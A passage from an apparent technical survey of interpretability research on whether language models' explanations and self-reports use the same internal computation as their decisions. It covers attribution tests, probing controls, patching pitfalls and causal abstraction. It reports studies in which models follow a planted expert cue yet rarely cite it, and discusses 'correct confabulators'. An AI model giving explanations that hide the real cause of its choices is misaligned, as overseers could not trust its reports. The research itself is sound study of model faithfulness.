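Atkinson and colleagues then compared the weights behind decisions and reports. For each of 32 new characters, they trained two small adapters on the same data, one on top of the early checkpoint and one on top of the late checkpoint. Both checkpoints already contained the general machinery for the task, so the adapters should have had little to learn except the new preferences. In every pair, both models decided well, scoring at least 0.9. Report accuracy was below 0.3 for the model built on the early checkpoint and above 0.9 for the model built on the late one.

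The researchers gradually increased the strength of each small adapter from zero to full. They used a form of attribution patching to calculate how much each row of the adapter's weight matrices contributed to the change in the output, once for decisions and once for reports. Attribution similarity is the cosine similarity between the two sets of scores.

| | Accurate reporters | Inaccurate reporters |
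|---|---|---|
| Average attribution similarity | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Standard deviation | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Most important layer for decisions | 38 | 49 |
| Most important layer for reports | 38 | 38 |

The difference between the averages is 0.26, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.36. It was 0.21 in a smaller sample that the researchers did not select for performance. But it was at most 0.10 when they approximated the attributions more coarsely, with three steps or fewer instead of seven.

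Reports relied most on layer 38 in both groups, so the groups differ in where the decision gets its information. In the inaccurate reporters, the weights that mattered most for choosing were 11 layers later than those that mattered most for reporting. The model evidently chose using preferences that were not available to its reports.

Attribution scores are estimates, so the researchers also intervened directly. They ranked an adapter's weight matrices by their importance for one task, switched on only the top k, and tested the model on the other task. The share of the adapter's effect that this recovered is

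1 − KL(full ‖ top k) / KL(full ‖ none),

where "none" means that the whole small adapter is off. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices than inaccurate ones to recover the same share. Randomly chosen matrices also recovered more in the accurate reporters. The researchers take this as a further sign of shared weights, but it could also mean that those adapters store their information more redundantly.

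A more serious problem is that all the accurate reporters were built on the late checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones on the early checkpoint. Longer training could have raised attribution similarity for reasons unrelated to reporting. Atkinson and colleagues partly address this by comparing the 100 original characters within the early checkpoint, where report accuracy varied by character. Characters with more accurate reports had higher attribution similarity, but the correlation was only 0.197 (confidence interval 0.006 to 0.375). The researchers call this result "a sign of life".

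### A standing cause rather than a past decision

The report prompt asks the model how it weighted the attributes "while making your decision", but the model made its decisions in other conversations, whose keys and values were no longer available. It therefore couldn't have read any state left by a decision when it wrote its reports. The decisions and reports can still have a common cause in the trained weights, which hold the character's preferences.

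Suppose the model misreads a number one time and chooses a noisy washing machine for Gregor Samsa, who dislikes noise. If we ask about his preferences in a new conversation, the shared weights will lead it to report that he dislikes noise. This correctly describes how the model usually chooses for him, but not why it chose that machine. The report is therefore grounded in the preference but not in the decision.

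That is still useful to a developer who wants to know what a model tends to favor. It also bears on what Singh and colleagues call causal bypassing, in which training gives a model both a preference and a separate stored fact about that preference. If the reports relied on the separate fact, they would probably use different weights from the decisions, and attribution similarity would be low. The higher similarity among accurate reporters is therefore evidence against causal bypassing for the group as a whole.

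### Correct confabulators

The score is much less informative about any one model. An accurate reporter one standard deviation below its group's average has an attribution similarity of 0.08, the same as the average for inaccurate reporters. Atkinson and colleagues conclude that their method distinguishes groups but not individuals. They regard a high score as sufficient evidence that a model reports accurately, and a low score as weak evidence that it doesn't. A high score may not be sufficient evidence outside their experiment, because a route that reads m and reports the opposite also shares the decision's components.

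They suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", a model that gives the right report by a mechanism unconnected to its decisions. In the worked example, the version of route 2 with a separate copy is such a model. Damaging the component behind its decision would not change its report.

Because the characters' preferences are random, a model that confabulated accurate reports of them could not have guessed them by common sense. It would have to have learned them in training and stored them twice, once for choosing and once for reporting. Its reports would be accurate only as long as the two copies matched. Further training could change how the model chooses for Gregor Samsa without changing its report of his preferences.

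A low score could also come from errors in the attribution scores, so it isn't enough to identify such a model. A more direct test would be to remove the matrices that matter most for an adapter's decisions and check whether its reports stay accurate. If the reports stay accurate, they don't depend on those matrices.

### Confidence in an answer

In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied another pair of outputs that may draw on the same parts of a network: a model's answer to a factual question and an estimate of whether it knows the answer. The estimate came from a probe trained on the model's last-layer activations to predict how often the model would answer correctly. They blanked out the subject of each question, then restored the original activations at one location at a time. Largely the same locations brought back both the right answer and the probe's confidence. In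 most of the eight models, the effect on the probe explained more than 60 percent of the variation in the effect on the answer.

They also switched off one attention layer or feed-forward network at a time. The effects on accuracy and confidence matched less closely, with a median of 33 percent of the variation explained, but the match was still better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset. But switching off a layer can damage a model's language in general, so some of this match may have little to do with factual recall. The probe also reads the same final activations the model uses to produce its answer, so some overlap was likely anyway. Because the confidence comes from a probe, the result doesn't show that a model's stated confidence relies on the same parts.

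Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied how models state their confidence in an answer, mainly using Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt contained a question, the model's answer and a request to state its confidence. They replaced the activation at the line break just after the answer with one from a different question. If the model had been confident about the original question and unsure about the other, its stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer in the prompt were unchanged. In the reverse case, it rose. By blocking attention between selected positions, they found that the model gathers information from the answer, stores an assessment at the line break and retrieves it when it states its confidence.

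This is a case of shared state, because the stated confidence depends on something the model computed about that answer. But that assessment is not the state that produced the answer. When Kumaran and colleagues pushed the activations toward high or low confidence at the position that generates the answer's first token, the stated confidence didn't change. If explanations work the same way, a model's account of why it chose B could depend on an assessment it formed only after choosing.

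## Which controls must evidence of reuse survive?

The experiments on shared effects and shared components each produce a number, such as a correlation between two maps or the share of an effect that a few components recover. This number can be high even if the explanation never uses the variable behind the decision. A component may matter because the model needs it to write any fluent sentence. An activation copied from another run may change the output only because it doesn't fit the rest of the current run. A researcher may be able to decode a variable from the activations even though no later part of the network uses it.

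Suppose the artificial model computes m for its decision but produces its report by route 3, which reads only c. A probe can then recover m perfectly from the model's internal state, even though the report doesn't use m. If we erase m and hold the answer fixed, the report stays the same. But in a real network one vector holds many variables, so almost any edit to it will change the report a little. The researcher therefore needs a null control, which is the same measurement with the identity of the tested variable removed. If erasing m moves the report by 0.30 on some scale and the null control moves it by 0.25, only the difference of 0.05 is evidence that the report uses m.

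### Decodable is not the same as used

A probe can be accurate because of its own capacity to learn, as Hewitt and Liang showed in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task that gave every word a random label, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing each word's label. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 percent on the real labels and 92.8 percent on the random ones, while a linear probe scored 97.2 and 71.2 percent. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. It was 4.5 points for the probe with a hidden layer and 26 points for the linear probe, so the linear probe's accuracy is much better evidence about ELMo.

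*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes this design because a word in the control task always has the same label, while real words are often ambiguous. The control can therefore be a trivial task that is nothing like language. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still presents selectivity as the baseline for probes. But even a highly selective probe shows only that the network encodes a property.

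In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a network uses a property by removing it. They trained a linear probe on the activations from which the language model BERT predicts words, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. BERT predicted about 94 percent of words correctly before any deletion.

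| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Words right after removing the property (%) | Words right after removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginnings of phrases | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

The probe could identify the beginnings of phrases well, but BERT predicted words just as accurately without that information. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used it in earlier layers. Removing the part of speech lowered accuracy far more than removing random directions did, which is good evidence of use. Removing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 87 points, the largest drop in the table, but removing random directions lowered it by 82. Both drops were large because the procedure deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions, which left little of BERT's activations, so the result is weak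 evidence that BERT used grammatical relations.

### A patch that opens a new path

An intervention with a large effect can still mislead, because a patch can change an output through a path the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Their smallest example is a network that turns an input x into three hidden units with the values x, 0 and x. It multiplies these by 0, 2 and 1 and adds the results, so the output equals x. Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first is multiplied by 0, and the second is always 0, although changing it would change the output.

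If we copy only the component along the sum of the first two units from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. Copying the third unit instead would give the same output. The patch works because variation in the first unit activates the second, which is otherwise dormant.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the task of naming who received a gift. They searched one feed-forward layer for a direction that would reverse the model's preference for the right name. Copying that direction weakened the preference by 46.7 percent, although copying the whole layer's activation strengthened it by 8 percent. When they removed the part of the direction with no path to the output, copying the rest weakened the preference by only 13.5 percent. They also found a direction in the residual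 stream, the vector that passes from layer to layer. Copying it weakened the preference by 140.7 percent, enough to reverse it on average, and by 127.5 percent after the same removal. They consider copying directions in the residual stream less prone to the problem.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion and regard it as a fact about how networks represent information. They calculate that the removal test would also reject the third unit in the small network, because what remains of that unit's direction after the removal produces only 20 percent of the original change. However, their calculation leaves the remaining vector at its reduced length. If we scale it back to length 1, it produces the full change from 1 to 5, but so does the remainder of the misleading direction, so the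 test can't separate the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial there and rest their case on GPT-2. Wu and colleagues find that evidence weak too, because copying the feed-forward direction changed the model's answer only 4.2 percent of the time.

This problem can mislead tests of reuse. Suppose the artificial model explains itself by route 2, which recomputes c AND t. In a real network of this kind, a researcher searching for a direction that changes the report might find one that combines m with a dormant direction. Here m varies but doesn't feed into the report, whereas the dormant direction does feed into it. Copying the combined direction would make route 2 look like route 1.

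### An experiment with a known cause

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. It recommends testing every finding against explicit null models, such as the same network with random weights. The random-weights comparison is too weak to support a claim of reuse, because a trained network differs from a random one in almost every respect. A stronger result in the trained network therefore doesn't show that the explanation depends on one particular variable.

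Eftekharizadeh therefore pairs each kind of evidence with a control that, as far as possible, removes only the identity of the variable. The variable is the option named in the false expert opinion. The main experiment used three models, and Llama-3.2-1B was added later under the same rules.

| Model | Rise in choosing the named option (percentage points) | Explanations that give the expert as the reason (%) |
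|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 | 1.75 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 6.43 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 | 1.37 |

A crude word search does not explain the low rates of mention. Eftekharizadeh screened all 8,464 explanations for mentions the search had missed and found eight. In seven of these, the 48-token limit had cut off the explanation just before the word for the expert. Qwen3-8B mentioned the expert more often after resisting the opinion (16.7 percent) than after following it (3.1 percent).

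For the internal tests, the prompt contained the expert's opinion, the question, an answer naming the wrong option X, and the words "Why did you choose (X)? Because". A second prompt was identical except that the expert favored another wrong option, X′. The answer stayed at X in both, so the change of cue could affect only the explanation. The main measurement used the model's probabilities for the explanation's first token. Let p be these probabilities with the original cue, p′ with the altered cue, and p* after an intervention. With u = log p′ − log p, the effect of the intervention is

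Δ = ⟨p* − p, u⟩ / ⟨p′ − p, u⟩,

where the brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A value of 1 means that the intervention moved the explanation as far toward the altered cue as changing the cue itself would have done.

Eftekharizadeh set the rules in advance and divided the questions into 202 for developing the tests, 298 for settling the remaining choices and 1,616 for the final analysis. Only the test of a recovered direction reached the final analysis, because the other two failed during development.

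### Components that matter for everything

The attribution test ranks components by how much of the cue's effect each one carries, to determine whether a few carry most of it. To check that the method works, Eftekharizadeh first applied it to the decision. The top 24 of 476 components in Qwen3-1.7B recovered 91 percent of the effect, 2.85 times as much as random components of the same kinds from the same layers. This check used only 35 questions and a cue other than the expert's opinion, so it shows only that the method can locate a large effect.

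For the explanation, the top 24 components recovered 2.42 times as much as random ones, which looks nearly as good, but the result failed a power gate on a separate set of questions. The gate tests whether the signal is strong enough to interpret. It required the effect to be at least twice its standard deviation and the top components to recover at least twice as much as random ones. The values were 0.57 and 1.85, so the apparent concentration may have been noise.

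The failure is weak evidence about whether the explanation uses the cue. Changing the named option barely changed the explanation's first token, so there was almost no effect to locate. The method can also miss a path that exists. When Eftekharizadeh scored the decision over a whole sequence of tokens instead of a single position, the ratio fell from 2.85 to 1.28, and one random component reproduced 104 percent of the effect. The random components also matched the top ones in layer and kind but not in general importance for producing text, a match that Eftekharizadeh's own standard requires.

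### Activations that move anything

The transport test copies activations from the decision pass into the explanation pass. In a first test on 40 questions, activations from a run with the true cue moved the explanation by 0.194, about a fifth of the effect of changing the cue. Activations from a run with the altered cue moved it by almost as much, 0.189, so the 0.194 shift alone is not strong evidence that the explanation uses information from the decision pass.

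We can divide such a pair of effects into a general part G, which is the same for both donors, and a part C that depends on which option the donor's cue named:

G = (Δ_X′ + Δ_X) / 2 and C = (Δ_X′ − Δ_X) / 2.

In the first run, G was about 0.19 and C about −0.003. Eftekharizadeh traced the effect to a misaligned patch, which had put activations from the tokens of the expert's opinion onto tokens of the question. The corrected run compared the donors with a neutral sentence of the same length, in which the expert "did not conclude what the answer is". In a further version, a sham, the expert recommended an option that didn't exist.

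| Run | General effect G | Cue-specific effect C |
|---|---|---|
| First run, misaligned | 0.19 | −0.003 |
| Corrected, with a neutral sentence | −0.005 (−0.050 to 0.035) | −0.001 (−0.020 to 0.011) |
| Sham, with a nonexistent option | −0.053 (−0.102 to −0.013) | 0.001 (−0.026 to 0.022) |

The ranges are 95 percent intervals. Correcting the misalignment of positions removed the apparent transport. After the correction, only the sham produced a general effect clearly different from zero, and that effect did not depend on which option the cue named. The interval for C still includes a cue-specific effect of about 2 percent of the natural one, in either direction.

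### A direction fitted to scrambled labels

The third test looks for the named option in the model's state h at the last token before the answer. For question i and named option c, Eftekharizadeh modeled this state as

h(i, c) = αᵢ + β_c + noise,

where αᵢ depends only on the question and β_c only on the option. Subtracting the state under X from the state under X′ removes the question and leaves β_X′ − β_X plus noise. That difference, scaled to length 1, is the direction v along which the state should move when the expert changes from X to X′. The fit for each question used only other questions. It predicted the differences with an R² of 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 would be perfect, so the named option was almost completely decodable.

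Eftekharizadeh then edited the state in two ways. Erasing removes whatever part of the state lies along v:

h ← h − ⟨h, v⟩v.

Replacing sets that part to the value it has under the altered cue. Both edits are rank-one, meaning they change the state along a single direction. The edit could affect the later tokens of the explanation prompt only through attention.

Each edit had two null controls. One used a random direction that matched the usual spread of the activations, to see whether any typical direction would have the same effect. The other came from the same fitting procedure, but with the option labels scrambled separately for each question. To pass, a result had to meet three conditions:

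- the 95 percent interval for the cue direction's own effect excludes 0;
- the null's effect is less than half the cue direction's, even at the upper end of the 95 percent interval for that ratio;
- the 95 percent interval for the null's effect lies between −0.10 and 0.10.

The last condition made no difference in practice, because the largest cue effect was only 0.0028. The table counts how many comparisons met the limit of one half. Each model had 12 comparisons, from two edits, two nulls and three random seeds.

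| Model | R² | Effect of erasing | Effect of replacing | Comparisons within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.938 | 0.0000 | −0.0002 | 0 of 12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.955 | 0.0028 | 0.0000 | 1 of 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.972 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 2 of 12 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.941 | −0.0006 | 0.0005 | 6 of 12 |

Qwen3-1.7B showed no effect, so there was nothing for a null control to reproduce. In Qwen3-8B, the effect of replacement was statistically distinguishable from zero, but only about 0.01% as large as the effect of changing the cue.

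The results for Llama-3.2-3B best show why a random-direction control isn't enough to establish that the explanation uses the cue. Erasing the cue direction had a clear effect, larger than that of erasing a random direction with all three seeds. But the direction from scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect.

This result is a failure under the rule, although the cue direction's effect exceeded the scrambled direction's by 0.0007 to 0.0011, and the interval for the difference excluded zero for two of the three seeds. The scrambled control may also be too strict. Scrambling changes the labels but not the activations, so the fit still combines real differences between runs in which the expert named different options. An R² of 0.95 implies that these differences lie almost entirely within the directions that encode the named option, and seven options give at most six such directions.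 A random mixture of the differences probably lies there too, so erasing it would remove some information about the cue. In that case, the result would show that the effect isn't specific to the direction from X to X′, but the effect could still depend on the expert's opinion.

### The size of the edit

Edits along two directions of the same length can differ in size. Erasing a direction removes only the part of the state that lies along it, so the size of the edit is |⟨h, v⟩|. Replacing that part with the corresponding part of the state for X′ makes an edit of size |⟨h(X′) − h(X), v⟩|. Eftekharizadeh measured these sizes for every comparison.

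In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing along the scrambled direction made edits 0.83 to 1.04 times as large as erasing along the cue direction, so that comparison was fair. Edits along the random direction were about 1.9 times as large. In Qwen3-8B, erasing along both control directions made larger edits than erasing along the cue direction, by factors of about 1.6 and 3.4, which may explain their larger effects.

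The audit matters most for Llama-3.2-1B, the only model that met the conditions against both nulls with all three seeds. It met them only for replacing, where the scrambled direction reproduced 16 to 23 percent of the cue direction's effect and the random direction 1 to 4 percent. But the edits for the cue direction were roughly three times as large as those for the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as those for the random direction. Eftekharizadeh still counts the result as a pass, because the rules didn't include edit size, and reports the imbalance beside it.

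The scrambled direction received about 0.37 times as large an edit as the cue direction and had about 0.2 times the effect. If effects grow in proportion to edits, an equal edit would have given it roughly half the cue direction's effect, right at the limit, so the pass might not hold if the edits were equal. The imbalance is hard to avoid in replacement edits, because the cue direction is fitted to the difference that the edit copies. A better design would scale all the edits to the same size.

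Llama-3.2-1B also shows that a model can make little use of information that is easy to decode from it. The expert's opinion changed its answers less than half as often as it changed Llama-3.2-3B's, yet the option the expert named was almost equally decodable from the two models. The 1B model's results also show why the final analysis needs questions that weren't used to settle analysis choices. Erasing the cue direction had an effect of 0.0018 on the questions used for those choices, with an interval that excluded zero, but an effect of −0.0006 on the final questions, with an interval that included zero.

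### Not established is not the same as absent

Under Eftekharizadeh's rule, a pass is necessary but not sufficient for the claim that the explanation uses the cue, because the edits may differ in size or the cue may differ in more than its identity. A failure shows only that one intervention, at one place and strength, produced no good evidence of reuse, so reuse is "not established" for the three main models.

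The design of the direction test limits what we can conclude from these failures. The test edited one position in layer 2 or 3, because Eftekharizadeh chose the layer where the named option was easiest to decode. At such an early layer, the model may have done little more than copy the expert's letter. If it combines that letter with the question in a later layer, the edit comes before the state that most resembles m. The model may also hold copies of the information at other positions, as in Li's experiment, where models stored conclusions at punctuation and line breaks. The expert's sentence also remained in the prompt, so the edit would barely affect an explanation pass that rereads it. In the artificial model, this corresponds to editing one copy of c and leaving the original in place, so routes 2 and 3 would both still work.

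The two prompts also differ both in which letter the expert favors and in whether the expert agrees with the answer in the transcript. The expert agrees with that answer when favoring X and contradicts it when favoring X′, so an effect could come from either the letter or the agreement. Agreement matters here because "I followed the expert" can be true only if the expert favored the chosen answer. Adding a comparison between two cues that both contradict the answer could separate the two. If the explanation changed only when agreement changed, it would be responding to agreement and not to the letter.

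Some of the explanations were also for decisions the model never made, because the answer to be explained was always X, even when the model had resisted the expert. Llama-3.2-1B resisted on 1,005 of the 2,116 questions. The main measurement covered only the first token after "Because", and at least 96 percent of the edits left the written explanation unchanged. All four models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards. A sentence inserted into the prompt may also affect a model differently from a bias learned in training.

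### Which controls the positive studies ran

The positive results differ a good deal in how well they would meet the same standard. Guo and colleagues used two other versions of the model as controls for the correlation of 0.89 behind introspective coupling. But they report no check on the size of the edits, and no patch from a question with the same answer and explanation, which would show how much any activation from another question moves the two outputs. Their patches reproduced up to about 40 percent of the other question's output, which is a substantial effect, but each patch used a whole activation, which carries everything that differs between the two questions.

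Atkinson and colleagues tested randomly chosen weight matrices as a control. This was useful because the results suggest that part of the accurate reporters' advantage may be general.

Lindsey compared trials with and without an injected concept. Singh and colleagues point out that "my activations were intervened on" and "my current state is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials, so accuracy can't show which of the two the model was reporting. In the experiment with the prefilled word "bread", Lindsey used a more specific control, injecting a different concept, and showed that the report depended on which concept was injected. Zou and colleagues also ran a specific test when they asked models to locate an injection among ten words, because a model couldn't work out which position to name from a general disturbance.

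Afendulev and colleagues' experiment came closest to passing the test that Eftekharizadeh's transport experiment failed, because the reports switched only when the copied keys and values came from a run with the other kind of document. The edit sizes would still be worth checking, since two runs with the same kind of document may already have more similar activations, which would make copying between them a smaller edit.

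Their method could also give the expert's opinion a fairer test than editing one direction at one position. A researcher could take a run in which the expert favored X and copy its keys and values at all the question and answer tokens into a run in which the expert favored X′. The answer would stay at X. As a null control, the researcher could copy from another run in which the expert also favored X′. If the explanation moved toward X only when the keys and values came from the run in which the expert favored X, it would depend on something the earlier computation had stored about the expert's opinion, even with a different opinion still in the prompt.

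## When does a network implement an algorithm?

Even a well-controlled patch of this kind wouldn't show what either pass does with the expert's opinion, which matters for the *same algorithm* sense of "the same reasoning". To compare the steps of two passes, we first need to know when a single network follows a given series of steps.

A network can match an algorithm's outputs without implementing the algorithm. The rule in the worked example, (c AND t) OR s, gives the same answers as (c OR s) AND (t OR s) on all eight inputs, but the second formula never computes m. Causal abstraction also requires that changing a step of the algorithm have the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. Researchers first developed the theory for causal models in general, and *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied it to neural networks.

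### An algorithm as a causal model

A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for each one, which computes its value from the values of other variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use the example of an algorithm that compares two pairs of things. It checks whether "x₁ equals x₂" has the same truth value as "x₃ equals x₄":

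- B₁ = 1 if x₁ = x₂, and 0 otherwise;
- B₂ = 1 if x₃ = x₄, and 0 otherwise;
- C = "same" if B₁ = B₂, and "different" otherwise.

An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules unchanged. If we set B₁ to 0, C may change, but B₂ can't. In an interchange intervention, the fixed value is the one the variable would have had on a different input. The input the model is processing is called the base, and the input that supplies the value is called the source.

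In the base input (1, 1, 2, 5), the first pair is equal and the second is not, so C is "different". In the source input (4, 6, 7, 7), only the second pair is equal, so C is again "different". If we run the base with B₁ from the source, B₁ and B₂ are both 0 and C becomes "same", a result neither input gives by itself.

### A network that compares two pairs

A neural network is a causal model too, with a variable for each unit and rules that come from the weights. The network that Geiger, Harding and Icard built by hand uses the function ReLU(n) = max(0, n). Its first layer has four units:

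h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

At most one unit in each pair is above 0, so h₁ + h₂ is the gap a = |x₁ − x₂|, and h₃ + h₄ is the gap b = |x₃ − x₄|. The second layer computes ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b. The output adds the first two and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others:

y = |a − b| − 0.99(a + b).

We read y as "same" if it is at most 0. If both gaps are 0, y is 0. If only one gap is 0, y is 0.01 times the other, which is just above 0, so the network correctly gives "different". If neither gap is 0, the subtraction normally makes y negative. (The original network applies a final ReLU, which turns negative outputs into 0 and doesn't affect the reading.)

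The algorithm's B₁ should correspond to h₁ and h₂ together. To test this, we copy the values of both units from the source run into the base run.

| Run | a | b | y | Network's answer | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 1, 2, 5) | 0 | 3 | 0.03 | different | different |
| Source (4, 6, 7, 7) | 2 | 0 | 0.02 | different | different |
| Base, with h₁ and h₂ from the source | 2 | 3 | −3.95 | same | same |
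| Base, with h₁ alone from the source | 0 | 3 | 0.03 | different | same |

Copying both units gives "same", as the algorithm predicts. Neither run produced that answer, so a general disturbance is unlikely to explain it. The last row tests the mistaken idea that h₁ alone encodes B₁. In the source run, x₂ is larger than x₁, so h₁ is 0 and the inequality shows up only in h₂.

### The general condition

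Let L be the network (the low-level model) and H the algorithm (the high-level model). We need two translations. The map τ turns a state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and the map ω turns an intervention i on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact transformation of the network if, for every intervention that ω covers,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

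On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. Both must give the same values for all of the algorithm's variables, including the intermediate ones.

Constructive abstraction is a special case in which the value of each variable in the algorithm depends only on its own group of network variables, and the groups don't overlap. In the example, τ gives B₁ the value 1 if h₁ = h₂ and 0 otherwise. The second layer has no counterpart in the algorithm, so τ ignores it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) show in *Causal Abstraction* that every such translation consists of three operations: ignoring some variables, merging others into groups, and merging values. Here, merging values means that gaps of 2, 7 and 50 all count as "unequal".

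The condition doesn't cover every state we could force on the network. For example, no input makes h₁ and h₂ both 5. If we set them both to 5, τ would translate this as an equal pair, but the second layer would compute a gap of 10. Interchange interventions avoid this problem for a single group because they use only values that the group takes on some real input.

### When the match is imperfect

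A trained network rarely meets the condition exactly, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the base and the source are always the same input, the interventions change nothing, and IIA equals the rate at which the network and the algorithm agree without intervention.

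Suppose we wrongly assume that h₁ alone encodes B₁. If each input is 0 or 1, there are 16 possible combinations of inputs and 256 ways to choose a base and a source. The network gives the answer the algorithm predicts in 176 of them, so IIA is 0.69. With h₁ and h₂ together, IIA is 1. IIA can therefore be well above the 0.5 expected from guessing even when we have located only half of a variable.

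IIA is one measure of approximate abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe a family of such measures, in which the researcher chooses how to compare two states, which interventions to test and how to combine the results. These choices can greatly affect the result. The hand-built network is right only if the larger gap is at most 199 times the smaller one, or if one of them is 0. On (0, 200, 0, 1), y is 0.01, so the network answers "different" although neither pair is equal. If we drew whole numbers from 0 to 1,000 at random, IIA would still be about 99.5 percent. A measure based on the worst case would reveal the failure, and is the better choice if a single error could be dangerous.

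IIA also checks less than the general condition. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that IIA uses only the algorithm's output under the intervention, not its variables or rules. Algorithms with different internal steps can therefore get the same score if they produce the same outputs under the tested interventions.

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) developed a way to interpret an intermediate score. They trained GPT-2 small on a task with the same form as our worked example, (c AND t) OR s, where c, t and s stand for comparisons between tokens. The model saw only inputs and correct answers, so it could have learned either of the two equivalent formulas. At one site, IIA for the final answer was about 0.78. They then sorted the inputs into two groups within which almost every swap worked. c AND t was always false in one group and always true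 in the other.

When c AND t is false, the answer is s, so a site that holds only s will seem to hold the whole answer for these inputs. Such a site would have an IIA of 0.81, close to the measured score, if c, t and s were each true half the time. At another site, Li, Tan and colleagues found a nearly perfect match for c AND t, and they conclude that the model uses the first formula. Their case would be weaker if someone also found states that encode c OR s and t OR s.

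An algorithm can also describe a network well on some inputs and badly on others. The same researchers gave Gemma-2-2B ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and asked who had filled a cup. They used swaps to test whether the model first finds the position of the right statement and then retrieves the name from it. The swaps mostly worked as predicted for statements near the beginning or end of the list, but often failed for those in the middle. The model answered more than 98 percent of the questions correctly, so it evidently had another way to find the names in the middle.

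### Learning where a variable is

In the hand-built network, we knew which units to copy. In a trained network, a variable may be spread over many units, each of which also helps to encode other variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes x₁ AND x₂. Its two hidden units are

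h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and it outputs "true" if their sum is above 1.8. Only the input (1, 1) reaches this threshold, with a sum of 1.88.

Suppose h₁ encodes x₁. Then copying h₁ from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) should make the output "true", but the sum is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and the output stays "false". The test fails because the hidden units are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate the axes back, the first coordinate is x₁ and the second is x₂. Copying the first coordinate between the same runs gives a sum of 1.88 and the output "true". The algorithm is therefore a good description of the network, but its variables don't correspond to individual hidden units.

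Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the right coordinates by training. It looks for a set of directions R along which the network encodes a variable, and replaces only the part of the base activation that lies along them:

h ← h_base + R Rᵀ(h_source − h_base).

After each replacement, DAS compares the network's output with the algorithm's output under the matching intervention, then adjusts R to reduce the difference. The network's weights stay fixed. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to Alpaca, a large language model.

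Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied DAS to small networks trained to compare two pairs of random vectors. The table shows the best first-layer IIA for three algorithms that solve the task.

| What the algorithm computes as an intermediate step | Best IIA |
|---|---|
| Whether each pair is equal | 1.00 |
| Whether the first pair is equal | 0.99 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 |

Searching over groups of individual units, without rotation, reached only 0.60 for the first algorithm. The DAS scores may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers measured them on the same data they used to find the directions. But the same procedure scored no better than guessing for the third algorithm, so the results are good evidence that the networks compute equality in the first layer.

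DAS searches for a match between the network and the algorithm, so it may create one. Geiger, Wu and colleagues checked this on networks with random weights, which performed the task at chance. DAS couldn't raise IIA when the hidden layer was small, but it could when the layer was far larger than the input, which gave it more random structure to search.

Under Geiger, Harding and Icard's definition, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network after a permitted change of variables, such as a rotation. The restriction to permitted changes is important because *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, a network can be matched to any algorithm if any change of variables is allowed.

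### Patching and mediation as special cases

An activation patch is an interchange intervention on the network. Causal abstraction adds the same intervention on an algorithm to predict what the patch should do. Many patching experiments measure only whether copying an activation brings the output closer to the source run's output. That measure would be misleading in the example of the two pairs, because both runs output "different" and the patch should produce "same".

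Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that mediation analysis also tests a very simple algorithm, a chain of three variables X → Z → Y in which the input X affects the output Y only through the mediator Z. If this chain describes the network, the indirect effect through Z equals the total effect of changing the input. The chain doesn't specify what Z computes. In the hand-built network, h₁ and h₂ completely mediate the effect of x₁ and x₂, but so would two units that stored copies of x₁ and x₂.

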